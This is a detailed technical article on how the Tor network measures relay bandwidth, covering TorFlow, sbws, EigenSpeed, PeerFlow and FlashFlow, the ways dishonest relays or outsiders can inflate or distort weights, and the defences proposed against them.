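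The old ceiling didn't help either, because it evidently did not apply to relays that TorFlow had measured. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the authorities would credit no relay with more than 10 MB/s, and starlight asked on the ticket what had happened to that maximum. According to tyseom, another commenter, the five largest relays at the time had weights between 160,000 and 221,000, when a 10 MB/s ceiling would have limited them to 10,000.

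### Why Tor kept the self-report

In the first replies to the ticket, Dingledine, posting as arma (2015), suggested that the authorities never raise a relay's weight by more than some multiple at a time. A false weight would then take longer to build up, and people would have more chance to notice it. tyseom suggested a fixed cap of 250,000, just above the largest relay, which would have cut the weight of 2,150,000 by almost nine-tenths. But as with the 2007 ceiling, an operator could get round the cap by running more relays.

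Removing the self-report altogether was harder because TorFlow relied on it for a relay's capacity, while a test download only showed how crowded the relay was. robgjansen (2018) pointed out that a test of a fully loaded relay gets roughly 1/*N* of its bandwidth, where *N* is the number of other active downloads. A test would therefore get about 2 Mbit/s from either a 100 Mbit/s relay with 50 other downloads running or a 10 Mbit/s relay with five.

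starlight proposed replacing each relay's report with the average for its class, or with a constant such as 10,000 for exits and 1,200 for relays that can serve only as middles. After trying the idea in a spreadsheet, starlight concluded that it "does not seem to work" and suggested keeping the self-report but giving it less influence.

The balance formula suggests one reason. If every relay has the same assumed figure *a*, weights balance at $\sqrt{ac}$, so a relay with 100 times the capacity gets only ten times the weight. Fast relays would be partly idle while slow ones were overloaded. Perry's first formula would avoid this by building on each relay's previous weight, but a relay that favoured test traffic would then gain weight in every round.

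Tor therefore had to choose between using a figure that any relay could falsify and running a network that was slower for honest users. In 2014, a mailing-list user asked for an ungameable way to show relays' capacity, and Dingledine (2014) replied in *bandwidth authority algorithm is cracked*, "Ungameable is a much harder requirement." In 2018 teor, a Tor developer, closed Jansen's ticket as "wontfix" and moved the discussion to sbws, a replacement for TorFlow that was still in development. That August, juga (2018) added TorFlow's calculation to sbws in *Implement method to scale as Torflow*.

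### The measuring servers as a target

In 2019 five servers ran the TorFlow tests for the whole network. Because there were few of them and their addresses were fixed, relays could recognise their tests and outsiders could attack them. Jansen and colleagues estimated that flooding all five with enough junk traffic to stop them measuring properly would cost about $2,800 a month, assuming each server had a 1 Gbit/s connection. Flooding every relay in the network would have cost about $7.2 million a month.

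In a simulated network of 100 relays and 3,000 clients, the attack cut the median client's download speed by 80%, from 56 to 11 KiB/s, and raised its share of failed downloads from about 3% to 26%. The relays had as much capacity as before, but the total traffic they carried fell by 56% because weights based on bad measurements sent users to the wrong relays.

The real network might have withstood the attack better than the simulated one. The simulation had a single measuring server, whereas Tor takes the median of measurements from several, so an attacker would have to disrupt most of them. The simulation also left out countermeasures. Such an attack is easy to notice, and the measuring servers' internet providers could block most unexpected incoming traffic, because the servers only need to make outgoing connections.

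Disrupting the measurements can also help an attacker who runs relays. An attacker who could watch a measuring server's connections could interfere only while it was testing certain honest relays. Those relays' weights would fall and the attacker's share would rise, even if the attacker's own relays reported truthfully. If the measurements stopped, Tor would eventually give all relays equal weight, which would favour anyone with many slow relays.

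Jansen and colleagues thought the best remedy was probably to decentralise the measurements, for example by having relays test each other. Attackers would then have no small group of servers to flood, and relays would find the tests harder to recognise.

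## sbws and the network-wide speed tests

Tor kept its handful of measuring servers, called bandwidth authorities, and replaced the software on them. In 2018 its developers began writing the Simple Bandwidth Scanner, or sbws, because TorFlow had become hard to install and nobody maintained the libraries it depended on. In spring 2019 one of the six bandwidth authorities ran sbws and the other five ran TorFlow, according to the Tor Project. *onbasca* (Koppen, 2022) reports that a majority ran sbws by February 2022.

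### What sbws changed

sbws still times downloads through two relays, but it picks the second relay differently. It does away with TorFlow's slices, because a relay that started in a slow slice could get stuck there. Instead it pairs the relay it is testing with a random relay that is faster, so that the partner shouldn't hold the download back. This helps less at the top of the list, where a relay has few faster partners or none.

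The order of testing also changed. According to the Tor Project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, sbws first tests relays with no recent results, which favours new relays and those returning from a long absence.

TorFlow fetched files of fixed sizes, while sbws adjusts the size based on how long the last attempt took. Its downloads last 5 to 10 seconds, according to the Tor developer teor in Rob Jansen's thread *Measuring the Accuracy of Tor Relays' Advertised Bandwidths* (2019). teor also noted that sbws used one data stream at a time, and that Tor allowed a stream only 500 cells in transit, or about 243 KB of data. If a cell and its acknowledgement take 0.2 seconds to make the round trip, the stream can't exceed about 1.2 MB/s, or 10 Mbit/s. An idle relay with a 1 Gbit/s connection would therefore test at about 10 Mbit/s. Since April 2022, according to the Tor Project's *Changelog*,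 sbws has chosen exits that support congestion control, which adapts the limit to network conditions.

Each bandwidth authority now publishes its results as a bandwidth file. The authority's vote includes a hash of the file (a short fingerprint of the contents), so outsiders can match each vote to its measurements. The file also lists relays that sbws found but failed to measure. The Tor Project's *How aggregation and scaling works* requires at least two measurements of a relay, none older than 28 days. If the results cover less than 60% of the network, the authority should leave them out.

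The directory authorities then combine the votes by taking the low-median, which is the middle value or, if the number of votes is even, the lower of the two middle values. With four votes, it is the second lowest. An attacker would need to control three of the four authorities to push a relay's weight above every honest result, but only two to push it below them all.

### One measured term and one reported term

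Votes from sbws and TorFlow went into the same median for years, so the two programs had to produce comparable figures. sbws therefore kept TorFlow's method of scaling. The Tor Project's *Scaling bandwidths*, part of the specification for bandwidth files, gives the weight of relay *i* as

$$w_i = b_i\cdot\max\left(\frac{m_i}{\bar m},\ \frac{f_i}{\bar f}\right).$$

Here $m_i$ is the relay's average test speed, $f_i$ is TorFlow's second average, which excludes the slower tests, and $\bar m$ and $\bar f$ are their network averages. The remaining term, $b_i$, still comes from the relay. The specification uses the observed bandwidth for it, but in practice sbws uses the advertised bandwidth.

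Suppose five downloads through a relay run at 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 MB/s. Then $m_i$ is 2.4, and $f_i$, the average of the last two, is 3.5. If the network averages are 2.0 and 2.5, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4, and sbws uses the larger. A relay that reports 80 Mbit/s gets a weight of 112. If it reports 800 Mbit/s instead and the download speeds stay the same, its weight is 1,120.

The last step caps each relay at 5% of the network's total weight, according to the Tor Project's *Torflow aggregation and scaling*. This limit is loose because the relay tp1 from the first section would need 210 times its weight to reach it, and five relays at the cap would hold a quarter of the total weight.

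### How the previous weight kept new relays small

Early versions of sbws added a rule of their own. An older release note from the Tor Project describes it as limiting a relay's bandwidth to its consensus bandwidth. sbws multiplied the test ratio *r* by the relay's reported bandwidth or its previous consensus weight, whichever was lower:

$$w_{\text{new}} = r\cdot\min(b,\ w_{\text{old}}).$$

The rule made little difference for a busy relay that had been online for months. But a relay that has just returned from a long absence might have a weight of 2 and report 50. If its test ratio is 1.2, its weight rises to 2.4, then to 2.9, and it takes 18 such steps before the report is the lower figure. If the ratio is 1 or less, the weight never grows.

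An idle relay should have had a high ratio, since a test download shares it with almost no other traffic. The rule undermined this as well, because sbws also based the size of the download on the relay's consensus weight. A relay with a low weight got a small download, which finished before the connection reached full speed, so the relay appeared slow. juga0 (2021), in *chg*, gave both reasons when removing the rule in June. Operators got the change that August in version 1.3.0, and from then on sbws multiplied the ratio by the reported bandwidth alone.

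The change made honest new relays visible sooner by trusting every relay's report more. Under the old rule, a relay gained nothing by exaggerating its bandwidth as long as its previous weight was lower than the bandwidth it reported. In the simple load model used above for TorFlow, its weight would have settled at its true capacity. Under the new rule, a tenfold exaggeration again yields about a threefold gain.

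### The flood of August 2019

An honest report can also be far too low, and until 2019 nobody knew by how much across the whole network. Dingledine asked Rob Jansen to find out. *On the Accuracy of Tor Bandwidth Estimation* (Jansen and Johnson, 2021) begins by examining a year of published figures for 22,051 relays. Within a week, a relay's figures typically differed from their mean by 27% of that mean, averaged over all relays, although advertised bandwidth should hardly change if the relay's hardware stays the same.

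They then sent every relay they could reach a short burst of traffic. One machine with a 1 Gbit/s connection ran ten Tor clients and ten relays. Each client built a circuit through the target to one of the machine's own relays, sent data as fast as it could for 20 seconds, and got the same data back. Using ten circuits in parallel avoided the limits on a single stream. Twenty seconds was long enough to contain a full ten-second window, so the target would record the burst as its new observed bandwidth and report it in the usual way. The test relied on these reports and did not measure the relays' speed directly.

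The test began on 6 August 2019 and ran for 51 hours. It succeeded with 4,867 relays, while about 2,130 others timed out before the circuits were ready. The estimated capacity of the tested relays rose 53%, from 360 to 550 Gbit/s. The advertised bandwidth of the untested relays rose only from 41 to 45 Gbit/s over the same days, which is strong evidence that the test caused the larger rise.

| Position | Capacity discovered | Increase |
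|---|---|---|
| Exit | 30.0 Gbit/s | 32.6% |
| Guard | 91.2 Gbit/s | 40.1% |
| Middle | 61.3 Gbit/s | 157% |

Exit relays are the scarcest, so the first row matters most to users. Jansen and Johnson estimate that Tor could have handled 30 Gbit/s more traffic than expected.

The error varied widely among relays. The next table sorts the tested relays by their capacity after the test and shows what share of that capacity was missing from their earlier reports.

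| Relays by capacity after the test | Missing share, median relay | Missing share exceeded by one relay in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0% | 4.7% |
| Second quarter | 0% | 53.8% |
| Third quarter | 0.9% | 72.7% |
| Largest quarter | 32.5% | 89.4% |

A missing share of 89.4% means the relay could carry more than nine times what it had reported. The sorting exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because a big jump was likely to put a relay in the top quarter. Still, the median relay in the top quarter had been reporting only about two thirds of what it could carry.

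Relays that were often offline tended to have more undiscovered capacity. In the quarter of relays that gained most, the median relay had been online for 57% of the preceding year, compared with 93% in the quarter that gained least. Even among 379 exits that had been online for at least 75% of the year, a quarter had 10% or more of their capacity undiscovered, and one had 91%.

Jansen and Johnson call their total a lower bound because their machine could send at most 1 Gbit/s and many relays went untested. While the test was running, Jansen had pointed out that the total could also be too high. Jansen's script tested one relay at a time, so relays sharing a network card would each report the card's full speed, and the sum would count it several times. How much this added to the 550 Gbit/s is unclear. teor suggested grouping relays by address, platform or clock error to guess which ones shared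 a machine. An operator answered that little can be learned about the hardware from such signs, and that four relays on a large server may well run at full speed together.

The weights largely followed the new reports, which Dingledine had been unwilling to bet on. Among the quarter of relays that gained the most capacity, the chance of being chosen rose by 20% at the median and by 267% at the 90th percentile. The effect was temporary because a relay's bandwidth history covers five days, and the advertised figures fell again as the burst of test traffic dropped out of it. Ordinary traffic of about 200 Gbit/s was too little to keep relays with a combined capacity of 550 Gbit/s near their peaks.

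### A lower bound set by demand

Put simply, an honest relay's observed bandwidth is

$$b=\min(c,\ d),$$

where *c* is its capacity and *d* is the largest amount of traffic that anyone has sent it for ten seconds in the last five days. If *d* is smaller than *c*, the report contains no information about capacity except that it is at least *d*. An idle machine looks small however fast it is.

A new Tor relay starts by sending 125 KiB over each of four circuits, which gives it an observed bandwidth of 50 KiB/s if all goes well. That is about 0.4 Mbit/s, or 1/2,400 of the capacity of a 1 Gbit/s connection. Because the relay reports so little bandwidth, its weight stays low and it continues to get little traffic. sbws's tests help only partly, since a five-second download fills only half of the ten-second window over which observed bandwidth is averaged.

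Traffic counters on the links between accelerators would have the same limit, since even an accurate counter shows a low figure for a fast link if its owner sends little traffic over it.

The underestimates are also a security problem, even if no relay misreports its bandwidth. Weight is supposed to be hard for an attacker to get, because it requires providing bandwidth. But if a small relay gets credit for all its capacity and a typical large one for two thirds, the small relay gets about one and a half times as much weight per unit of capacity. Jansen and Johnson conclude that an attacker would do best with many small relays that stay online for weeks. In 2019 the authorities allowed two relays per IP address, which limited how many an attacker could run from each address. By November 2026 they allowed eight, as the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* page shows.

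The researchers also noticed that their speed test could serve as an attack. Anyone who sends a relay a burst of traffic can raise the bandwidth it reports, and then its weight, without controlling the relay. An internet provider that can watch certain relays could use this to steer more users towards them. The relays' reports would be true, so checking for false reports wouldn't help. Running the test on every relay on a schedule would remove most of the attacker's advantage. FlashFlow, proposed by Traudt and colleagues, goes further by having the measurers send each relay as much traffic as it can carry and count that traffic themselves.

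### Tor's own tests in 2021

Tor repeated the experiment in a single pass in May 2021, as Koppen announced in *New Test for Measuring the Accuracy of Tor Relays' Advertised Bandwidths* (Koppen, 2021). *New round of measuring the accuracy of Tor relays' advertised bandwidth* (Koppen, 2021) set out a four-week cycle for the autumn, with two weeks of repeated bursts, a week for the raised values to expire and a week off. The first run lasted from 25 August to 8 September, according to the Tor Project's *Relay speed test* (2021). The next lasted from 22 September to 7 October, according to a second Tor Project notice.

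Operators noticed the effect within days. In *Inflated throughput measures from torproject metrics?*, torix (2021) reported that the total for one group of relays had risen from about 45 to 67 in a week, and worried that "something seems a little out of control here". Koppen replied that the test had caused the increase, and that a flood of traffic from an attacker would raise the figures in the same way.

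Relay operators don't always welcome a more accurate bandwidth figure. The Tor Project warned that relays with higher figures would attract more traffic and might run out of memory or permitted connections. One of torix's relays failed during the test, though Koppen doubted that 20 seconds of traffic had caused the failure.

The shared-hardware problem from 2019 remained. An operator with two relays on one address asked whether the test accounted for this, and Koppen answered that it treated them as independent. The operator pointed out that both relays used the same network card. Koppen agreed that this was a fair point to consider in the evaluation, and thought there was a slight chance that the two bursts would overlap. The relays have to share the card's capacity only when the bursts overlap.

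### How Tor measures relays in December 2026

Tor still measures its relays with sbws and TorFlow's formula. Seven of the nine voting authorities were bandwidth authorities in October 2026, according to Nothing to Hide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health*, but they don't always all deliver results. On 13 November, the Tor Project's page showed measurements from four authorities, one more than the minimum Tor needs, and missing values for three. One of those three was longclaw, whose measurements had also been missing in February, according to an automatic notice from the Tor Project (2026).

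All four ran sbws 1.9.0, from December 2023, although version 2.2.0 had been out for a year. The older version gives priority to relays whose tests often fail, which the Tor Project lists as a potential opening for denial of service. The newer version stops doing this, among other changes.

The scanners are slow. Each of the four had results for between 9,569 and 9,733 relays, but some of these were four weeks old, and each scanner's estimated time to report on half the network was about 300 hours. Jansen and Johnson tested a similar number of relays in 51 hours with a single machine, although they used one burst per relay and sbws needs at least two measurements.

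A scanner's location also affects the speeds it measures. The average test speed at moria1, in the United States, was only 36 to 40% of the averages at the other three, in Germany and Austria. Dividing by the scanner's own average removes this overall difference, but not the advantage a relay gets from being close to a particular scanner.

The Tor Project's *Monitoring bandwidth changes in the Tor Network* says the authorities' totals should be about equal. Results for individual relays are much further apart. The table shows tp1 and three other relays, whose figures come from 1aeo's *View Relay "TORKeFFORG25"* and Nothing to Hide's *View Relay "elenagb1"* and *View Relay "artikel5ev4"*.

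| Relay | Date (2026) | Relay's own report | Authorities with a result | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORKeFFORG25 | 5 November | 433 | 5 | 496 | 800 | 1.6 |
| tp1 | 4 November | 313 | 5 | 248 | 464 | 1.9 |
| elenagb1 | 2 December | 114 | 6 | 80 | 176 | 2.2 |
| artikel5ev4 | 2 December | 61.9 | 6 | 44.8 | 152 | 3.4 |

Every authority multiplies the same report by its own test ratio, so these differences come almost entirely from the download tests. The implied ratios for artikel5ev4 range from 0.72 to 2.46. The low-median of its six results is 76.8, but the listing site shows 62.4, apparently because it counts the relay's own figure as the vote of each of the three authorities that have no measurement.

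Koppen announced a successor to sbws, onbasca (the Onion Bandwidth Scanner), in February 2022, and it is still in preparation. It keeps its results in a database instead of files, which should make the code easier to test and extend. It doesn't yet retry downloads with adjusted sizes as sbws does, according to the Tor Project's *Differences with sbws*. None of the four authorities that reported on 13 November was using it. The Tor Project's *README* for onbasca describes downloading through two relays and scaling the results by TorFlow's method, so the formula would still include the relay's own report of its bandwidth.

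## EigenSpeed and PeerFlow: relays measuring each other

Relays could recognise Tor's test downloads, and Tor still multiplied the results by the bandwidth each relay reported for itself. EigenSpeed (2009) and PeerFlow (2017) measure ordinary traffic instead. Every relay exchanges users' data with many others, so each can record how that data flowed and send its figures to the directory authorities. A relay has no special test to recognise, because any user's traffic may count towards its record. But the authorities have to rely on what relays report about each other.

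### EigenSpeed's weights, worked for four relays

Under EigenSpeed, each relay records the speed of the individual data streams it exchanges with every other relay. An authority could take the median of the speeds that others report for a relay. Snader and Borisov proposed a method of this kind in *Improving Security and Performance in the Tor Network through Tunable Path Selection* (2011). Traudt and colleagues object that an attacker who adds enough relays can control that median, because every relay's report counts equally.

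*EigenSpeed* (Snader and Borisov) gives more weight to reports from fast relays, partly because a slow relay can't tell how fast its partners are. This is circular, since the authority needs to know the relays' speeds to weight the reports it uses to calculate them. EigenSpeed solves this by repeating the calculation until the results stop changing, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages.

The authority puts the reports in a matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the speed that relay *i* reports for relay *j*. It ignores what relays report about themselves. Both ends of a connection should measure the same speed, so when their reports differ, the authority uses the lower one for both. The table shows a network with two fast relays, A and B, and two slow ones, C and D.

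| | A | B | C | D | Row total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 33.3% |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 33.3% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 16.7% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 16.7% |

To get the weights, the authority divides each row by its total, which gives a matrix $\bar T$. It starts with some set of weights $v_0$ and repeatedly computes

$$v_{n+1}=v_n\bar T.$$

Each round redistributes every relay's weight among the others in proportion to the speeds in its row. The weights settle at the principal eigenvector of $\bar T$, the set of weights that another round leaves unchanged. Because the lower-report rule makes the matrix symmetric, the eigenvector has a simple form:

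$$v_i=\frac{\sum_j T_{ij}}{\sum_j\sum_k T_{jk}}.$$

A relay's weight is its row total divided by the sum of all the row totals, so A gets 6/18.

If only C falsely reports a speed of 20 with D, nothing changes, because D's report of 1 is lower. If C reports zero for everyone else, it removes itself from the network. But if C and D both report 20, the lower figure is also 20, so each of their row totals rises from 3 to 22. Together they get 44/56, or 78.6%, of the weight instead of the 33.3% they deserve. Snader and Borisov call this the fat pipe attack.

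Their main defence is to start from trusted relays and stop early. If A and B are trusted and each start with half the weight, C and D's combined share changes as follows.

| Round | Honest reports | C and D both report 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 63.6% |
| Final | 33.3% | 78.6% |

With honest reports, the answer is correct after one round, but false reports need several rounds to take full effect. They take longer in a large network, because the colluding relays' real connections to the other relays are a tiny part of what they report.

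EigenSpeed then uses two checks to find relays that report false bandwidths. Its final version expels a relay whose weight rises by more than 10% between the first and second rounds. In the example, C's weight rises by 58%, from 16.7% to 26.3%. The authority also compares each relay's reports with the final weights and expels relays whose reports differ too much. D accounts for 91% of the bandwidth that C reports, but only 17% of what A or B reports. Expelled relays go into an "unevaluated" group with new relays.

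Snader and Borisov tested an early version in a simulation of 1,000 relays with bandwidths taken from Tor. The correlation between estimated and real bandwidth, on logarithmic scales, was above 0.9 even in the worst case. Even with early stopping, the ten colluding relays in the fat pipe attack inflated their weight about fourfold, and one rose from 287th place to third. Comparing their reports with the final weights caught seven of them, and the other three gained little.

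Tor never used EigenSpeed. In *Evaluate Active EigenSpeed/Hybrid Eigenspeed*, TorFlow's designer, posting as mikeperry (2012), said this was because the system could not measure fast relays. That is probably because EigenSpeed records the speed of single streams, which is about the same for every relay in a well-balanced network. Every relay would then get the same weight, which would unbalance the network.

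### Framed relays and traffic that never flowed

Johnson and colleagues attacked EigenSpeed before proposing PeerFlow. The simplest attack exploited the unevaluated group, in which each relay received 1/*n* of the weight in a network of *n* relays. A botnet of 20,000 hijacked computers could have joined Tor's 7,000 or so relays and held 74% of the weight without contributing any bandwidth. For their other attacks, Johnson and colleagues therefore assumed that Tor would give unevaluated relays almost no traffic. This limit would stop the botnet but make expulsion a severe penalty for an honest relay.

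An attacker can use the checks to get honest relays expelled. The malicious relays exchange real traffic with the trusted relays and with the honest relays they are targeting. They report zero for all other relays and falsely report fast connections among themselves. In the first round of the calculation, weight moves from the trusted relays to the malicious ones, and in the second it moves to the targeted relays. The targeted relays' weights rise sharply, which makes them look dishonest.

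Johnson and colleagues calculated how many honest relays the attack could frame, using a 2015 list of 5,589 Tor relays. With 5% of the relays trusted, 447 malicious relays with 1.92% of the bandwidth could frame 1,118 honest ones. With 30% trusted, 558 malicious relays with 3% of the bandwidth could frame only 112, though an attacker could repeat the attack with new relays. The attack frames only untrusted relays, so the damage would depend on how many of the largest 464, which supplied half of Tor's bandwidth, were trusted.

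Every framed relay's weight rose by more than 20%, twice the recommended limit, so raising the limit to 20% would not have protected them. A higher limit also lets malicious relays inflate their weights more. In a second attack, the malicious relays gave good service only to the trusted relays and again falsely reported fast connections among themselves. The table shows the largest gains Johnson and colleagues found while keeping the malicious relays' increases below 20%.

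| Trusted relays | Malicious relays | Share of bandwidth | Share of weight | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,191 | 3.49% | 98.2% | 28.1 |
| 10% | 2,235 | 3.70% | 93.9% | 25.4 |
| 20% | 1,117 | 3.70% | 79.5% | 21.5 |
| 30% | 1,397 | 6.52% | 48.5% | 7.4 |

Adjusting the other check doesn't help either, because the malicious relays' reports were closer to the final weights than those of honest untrusted relays. Any threshold that caught the liars would also have expelled the honest ones. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum inflation of 420 times, but its results contain nothing above 28.1.)

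These attacks need many relays. Tor allowed at most two relays per address at the time, so the attack in the first row would take about 2,100 addresses, and Tor's developers would surely notice the network almost doubling in size. But the attacker needs very little bandwidth, because most of the reported traffic was never sent.

### PeerFlow counts bytes

PeerFlow makes it harder for relays to benefit from vouching for each other. It counts the bytes that relays exchange instead of timing streams, and it weights each relay's influence on the result by how much traffic it has carried.

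Only the largest relays, which together hold 75% of capacity, measure other relays. Each divides the number of bytes it has exchanged with another relay by the probability that clients choose the measuring relay for its position in a circuit. If a guard that clients choose for 2% of circuits has exchanged 10 GB with relay R, the estimate for all guards together is 10/0.02 = 500 GB.

The authorities sort these estimates and trim both ends. With no trusted relays, they discard up to 25.6% of the voting weight at each end. Suppose four measuring relays estimate R's traffic as follows.

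| Voting weight | Estimate | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,000 GB | No |
| 30% | 520 GB | Yes |
| 30% | 480 GB | Yes |
| 20% | 100 GB | No |

The result is 500 GB, whereas a plain weighted average would be 2,120 GB. Adding a thousand new relays that had carried no traffic would not change the result, because they would have no voting weight.

If Tor has trusted relays, the authorities also estimate R's traffic from those relays' counts alone and use the result as a ceiling. A fixed fraction of the ceiling serves as a floor, which protects honest relays from colluders who report too little. With 20% of the network trusted, the floor is 53% of the ceiling.

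PeerFlow still has each relay report how much traffic it could carry, but uses the report only as an upper limit. A relay that claims spare capacity can get a weight up to 25% above the capacity it has demonstrated, and must carry more traffic before its weight can rise again. A tenfold exaggeration therefore raises a relay's weight by 25%, whereas under TorFlow it roughly tripled the weight.

A relay that carries much less traffic than expected, but reports that it could carry more, goes on probation. During the next period it can send dummy traffic to measuring relays, which count and return it. The relay is then credited with the capacity it has demonstrated. Without this step, an attacker could lower an honest relay's weight by keeping traffic away from it.

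### How much a PeerFlow relay can still cheat

If trusted relays hold a fraction $\tau$ of the weight in every position, a dishonest relay's inflation factor $\gamma$ is at most

$$\gamma\le\frac{2}{\tau}.$$

With 20% trusted, the limit is a factor of 10. Suppose an honest relay sends and receives a total of 100 GB, half on the users' side of the circuit and half on the websites' side. Trusted relays measure a fifth of this, 10 GB on each side, and dividing by 0.2 gives 50 GB per side. The authorities credit the relay with the larger side, which here is 50 GB. A dishonest relay could exchange all 100 GB with trusted relays on one side only, and dividing by 0.2 would then give 500 GB, ten times the honest figure.

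As with any inflated weight, the attacker's share of the whole network rises by somewhat less than $\gamma$. An attacker with a fraction $\varphi$ of the capacity gets at most

$$\frac{2\varphi/\tau}{1+2\varphi/\tau}.$$

With 20% trusted, an attacker with 1% of the capacity could get 9.1% of the weight, compared with an estimated 64% under TorFlow. An attacker with 10% could get half. To get the full factor of 2, the attacker would also have to forward no users' traffic, which Johnson and colleagues expect clients to notice.

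They thought trusted relays could plausibly carry 15 to 25% of Tor's traffic, because organisations close to the Tor Project ran many of the largest relays. The limit would then be between 13.3 and 8.

Without trusted relays, PeerFlow depends on the attacker being small. According to the conference slides of Johnson and colleagues, an attacker can gain a factor of 2 in one measurement period by carrying traffic on one side only. It can gain a further factor of 1.33 by dealing only with measuring relays, and 1.34 by avoiding those whose low estimates the authorities will discard. With the 25% allowance for growth, these factors multiply to about 4.5.

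The attacker's higher credited capacity then gives it more voting weight, which lets it concentrate its traffic on fewer honest relays and inflate its capacity again. In the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, the inflation stopped below a factor of 4.6 for attackers with up to 4% of the network. A larger attacker could eventually pass 25.6% of the voting weight, where trimming no longer removes all its false reports and its inflation had no limit. An attacker with more than 4% of the network is plausible, since a single operator openly held 6.74% of Tor's consensus weight in October 2026.

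Traudt and colleagues compare the systems with 20% of the network trusted and list factors of 21.5 for EigenSpeed, 10 for PeerFlow and 1.33 for their own FlashFlow. The EigenSpeed figure is the result of one particular attack, and someone might find a stronger one, whereas the PeerFlow figure is a calculated maximum.

### The costs of PeerFlow

Detailed byte counts could help an attacker trace users. A malicious website that had just sent a large file could look for a middle relay that had exchanged the same amount with the exit, and then for a guard that had exchanged that amount with the middle relay. PeerFlow therefore adds random noise to every count. The noise exceeds 23 MiB one time in ten. It is meant to stay below 10% of the count, so a pair of relays needs to exchange about 230 MiB for a usable result.

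Slow relays take a long time to exchange that much. Using Tor's traffic in January 2015, Johnson and colleagues estimated that relays with half of the network's capacity would each take 27.7 hours or less to measure, and relays with three quarters of it would each take 70.7 hours or less. Relays with 3.2% of the capacity would need more than two weeks.

The growth limit further slows an honest relay's rise to its proper weight, as *DiProber* also notes. A relay credited with a tenth of its capacity would need at least 11 increases of 25%. With periods of 27.7 hours, that takes about 13 days if the relay's traffic grows only as fast as its weight.

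New relays have no traffic to count, so PeerFlow first measures them the older way, with a test download. The test is recognizable and a relay can cheat on it, so Johnson and colleagues don't treat it as a security barrier. Clients then use new relays only as middle relays, the position that reveals the least about users, and new relays together get only a small share of selections, such as 5%. They become ordinary relays after one period of peer measurement.

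PeerFlow's effect on speed was small. In simulations of 498 relays, the network carried a median of 427 MiB/s with PeerFlow, 438 with TorFlow and 484 with ideal weights. PeerFlow's weights were much more accurate than TorFlow's, typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 rather than 10.5. The prototype didn't include probation, so the simulations didn't test the whole design.

In 2017 a participant in the Tor mailing-list thread *Analyzing bwauth disagreements* hoped that PeerFlow would become a priority, but noted that it had no specification or formal Tor proposal. Tor still uses test downloads to measure relay bandwidth.

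### Why peer reports need an outside anchor

EigenSpeed's lower-report rule works as long as one end of a connection is honest. A party that controls both ends can make them report any figure, and no one else sees whether the traffic flowed. Signed logs don't solve this, because two dishonest relays can sign a record of a transfer that never took place.

The same problem arises in file-sharing networks and others where participants report work they have done for each other. In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, Seuken and Parkes (2014) describe a participant who does 10 units of real work for someone, then creates three fake identities and reports that each has done 10 units of work for the participant. If trust passes fully from one participant to the next, all three identities can collect work in return. Seuken and Parkes prove that any system with such strong transitive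 trust is open to this kind of attack.

In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) showed that their earlier impossibility result fails under a stricter definition of what an attacker puts in and gains, and they replaced it with results that rest on different conditions. Even so, the pattern of reports alone can't distinguish fake identities from honest ones. A group of fake identities can copy an honest group's pattern exactly, so a rule based only on the pattern must score both groups alike.

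The verifier therefore needs evidence from outside the colluding group. In EigenSpeed, that evidence comes only from the trusted starting relays, and attackers evade this check by serving those relays well and inventing the rest of their measurements. In PeerFlow, trusted relays limit every other relay's result, and a relay's voting weight must come from traffic it has already carried.

An AI cluster can't rely on an honest majority, because one owner usually controls the accelerators at both ends of every link. If the owner can alter what the accelerators report, a thousand matching reports are no stronger evidence than one. A verifier would need to use accelerators whose reports the owner can't falsify, or to control one end of the measurement.

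## FlashFlow: measuring a relay by filling it

In FlashFlow, the tester controls one end of every measurement. A team of machines sends a relay more traffic than it can carry and counts how much comes back. This is a saturation test, so the result doesn't depend on how many users the relay has, what it reported last week or how fast other relays are. The August 2019 flood also filled relays, but each relay reported its own result.

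Traudt and colleagues also made no attempt to disguise the test, unlike TorFlow, whose disguise had failed. A relay always knows when FlashFlow is testing it, but it can score well only by carrying the traffic.

### One measurement from start to finish

Each bandwidth authority has its own team of a coordinator program and one or more measuring machines. The coordinator opens an authenticated connection to the relay and passes on the measuring machines' public keys, so that the relay accepts test traffic only from them. Without this check, anyone could use the test to flood a relay. A relay also accepts only one measurement per day from each team, or two in the version that the researchers later proposed to Tor.

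Together, the machines open 160 connections to the relay. On each connection they set up a circuit that ends at the relay, and for 30 seconds they send cells full of random bytes as fast as they can. The relay decrypts each cell as it would a user's cell and sends it back. The decryption matters because a fast relay may run out of processing power before network bandwidth. In a laboratory with a 10 Gbit/s link, Tor's software reached only 1.25 Gbit/s, with one processor core fully busy.

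Users keep their connections during the test, but the relay must hold their traffic to a fraction *r* of the total. Every second, the measuring machines tell the coordinator how many bytes came back, and the relay reports how many bytes of users' traffic it forwarded. If the machines counted $x_j$ bytes in second *j* and the relay claims $y_j$, the coordinator credits the relay with user traffic of

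$$\bar y_j=\min\left(y_j,\ \frac{x_j\,r}{1-r}\right).$$

The capacity estimate is the median of the per-second sums:

$$z=\operatorname{median}(x_1+\bar y_1,\ \ldots,\ x_{30}+\bar y_{30}).$$

A spike of a second or two therefore has almost no effect. The directory authorities then take the median of the teams' estimates, as they do with today's measurements.

### How much a relay can invent

The claim about users' traffic is the only part of the estimate that the measuring machines can't check. Take a relay that can carry 1 Gbit/s, with *r* at 0.25. If it is honest and busy, it returns 750 Mbit/s of test traffic and forwards 250 Mbit/s for users, so its estimate is 1,000 Mbit/s. A dishonest relay could drop its users, return 1,000 Mbit/s of test traffic and claim to have forwarded a great deal more. The coordinator would credit at most 1,000 × 0.25/0.75 = 333 Mbit/s of that claim, so the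 estimate would be 1,333 Mbit/s. In general, the inflation factor is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Under TorFlow, a bigger lie always gained more weight. Here, a false claim of 10,000 Mbit/s gains no more than one of 333.

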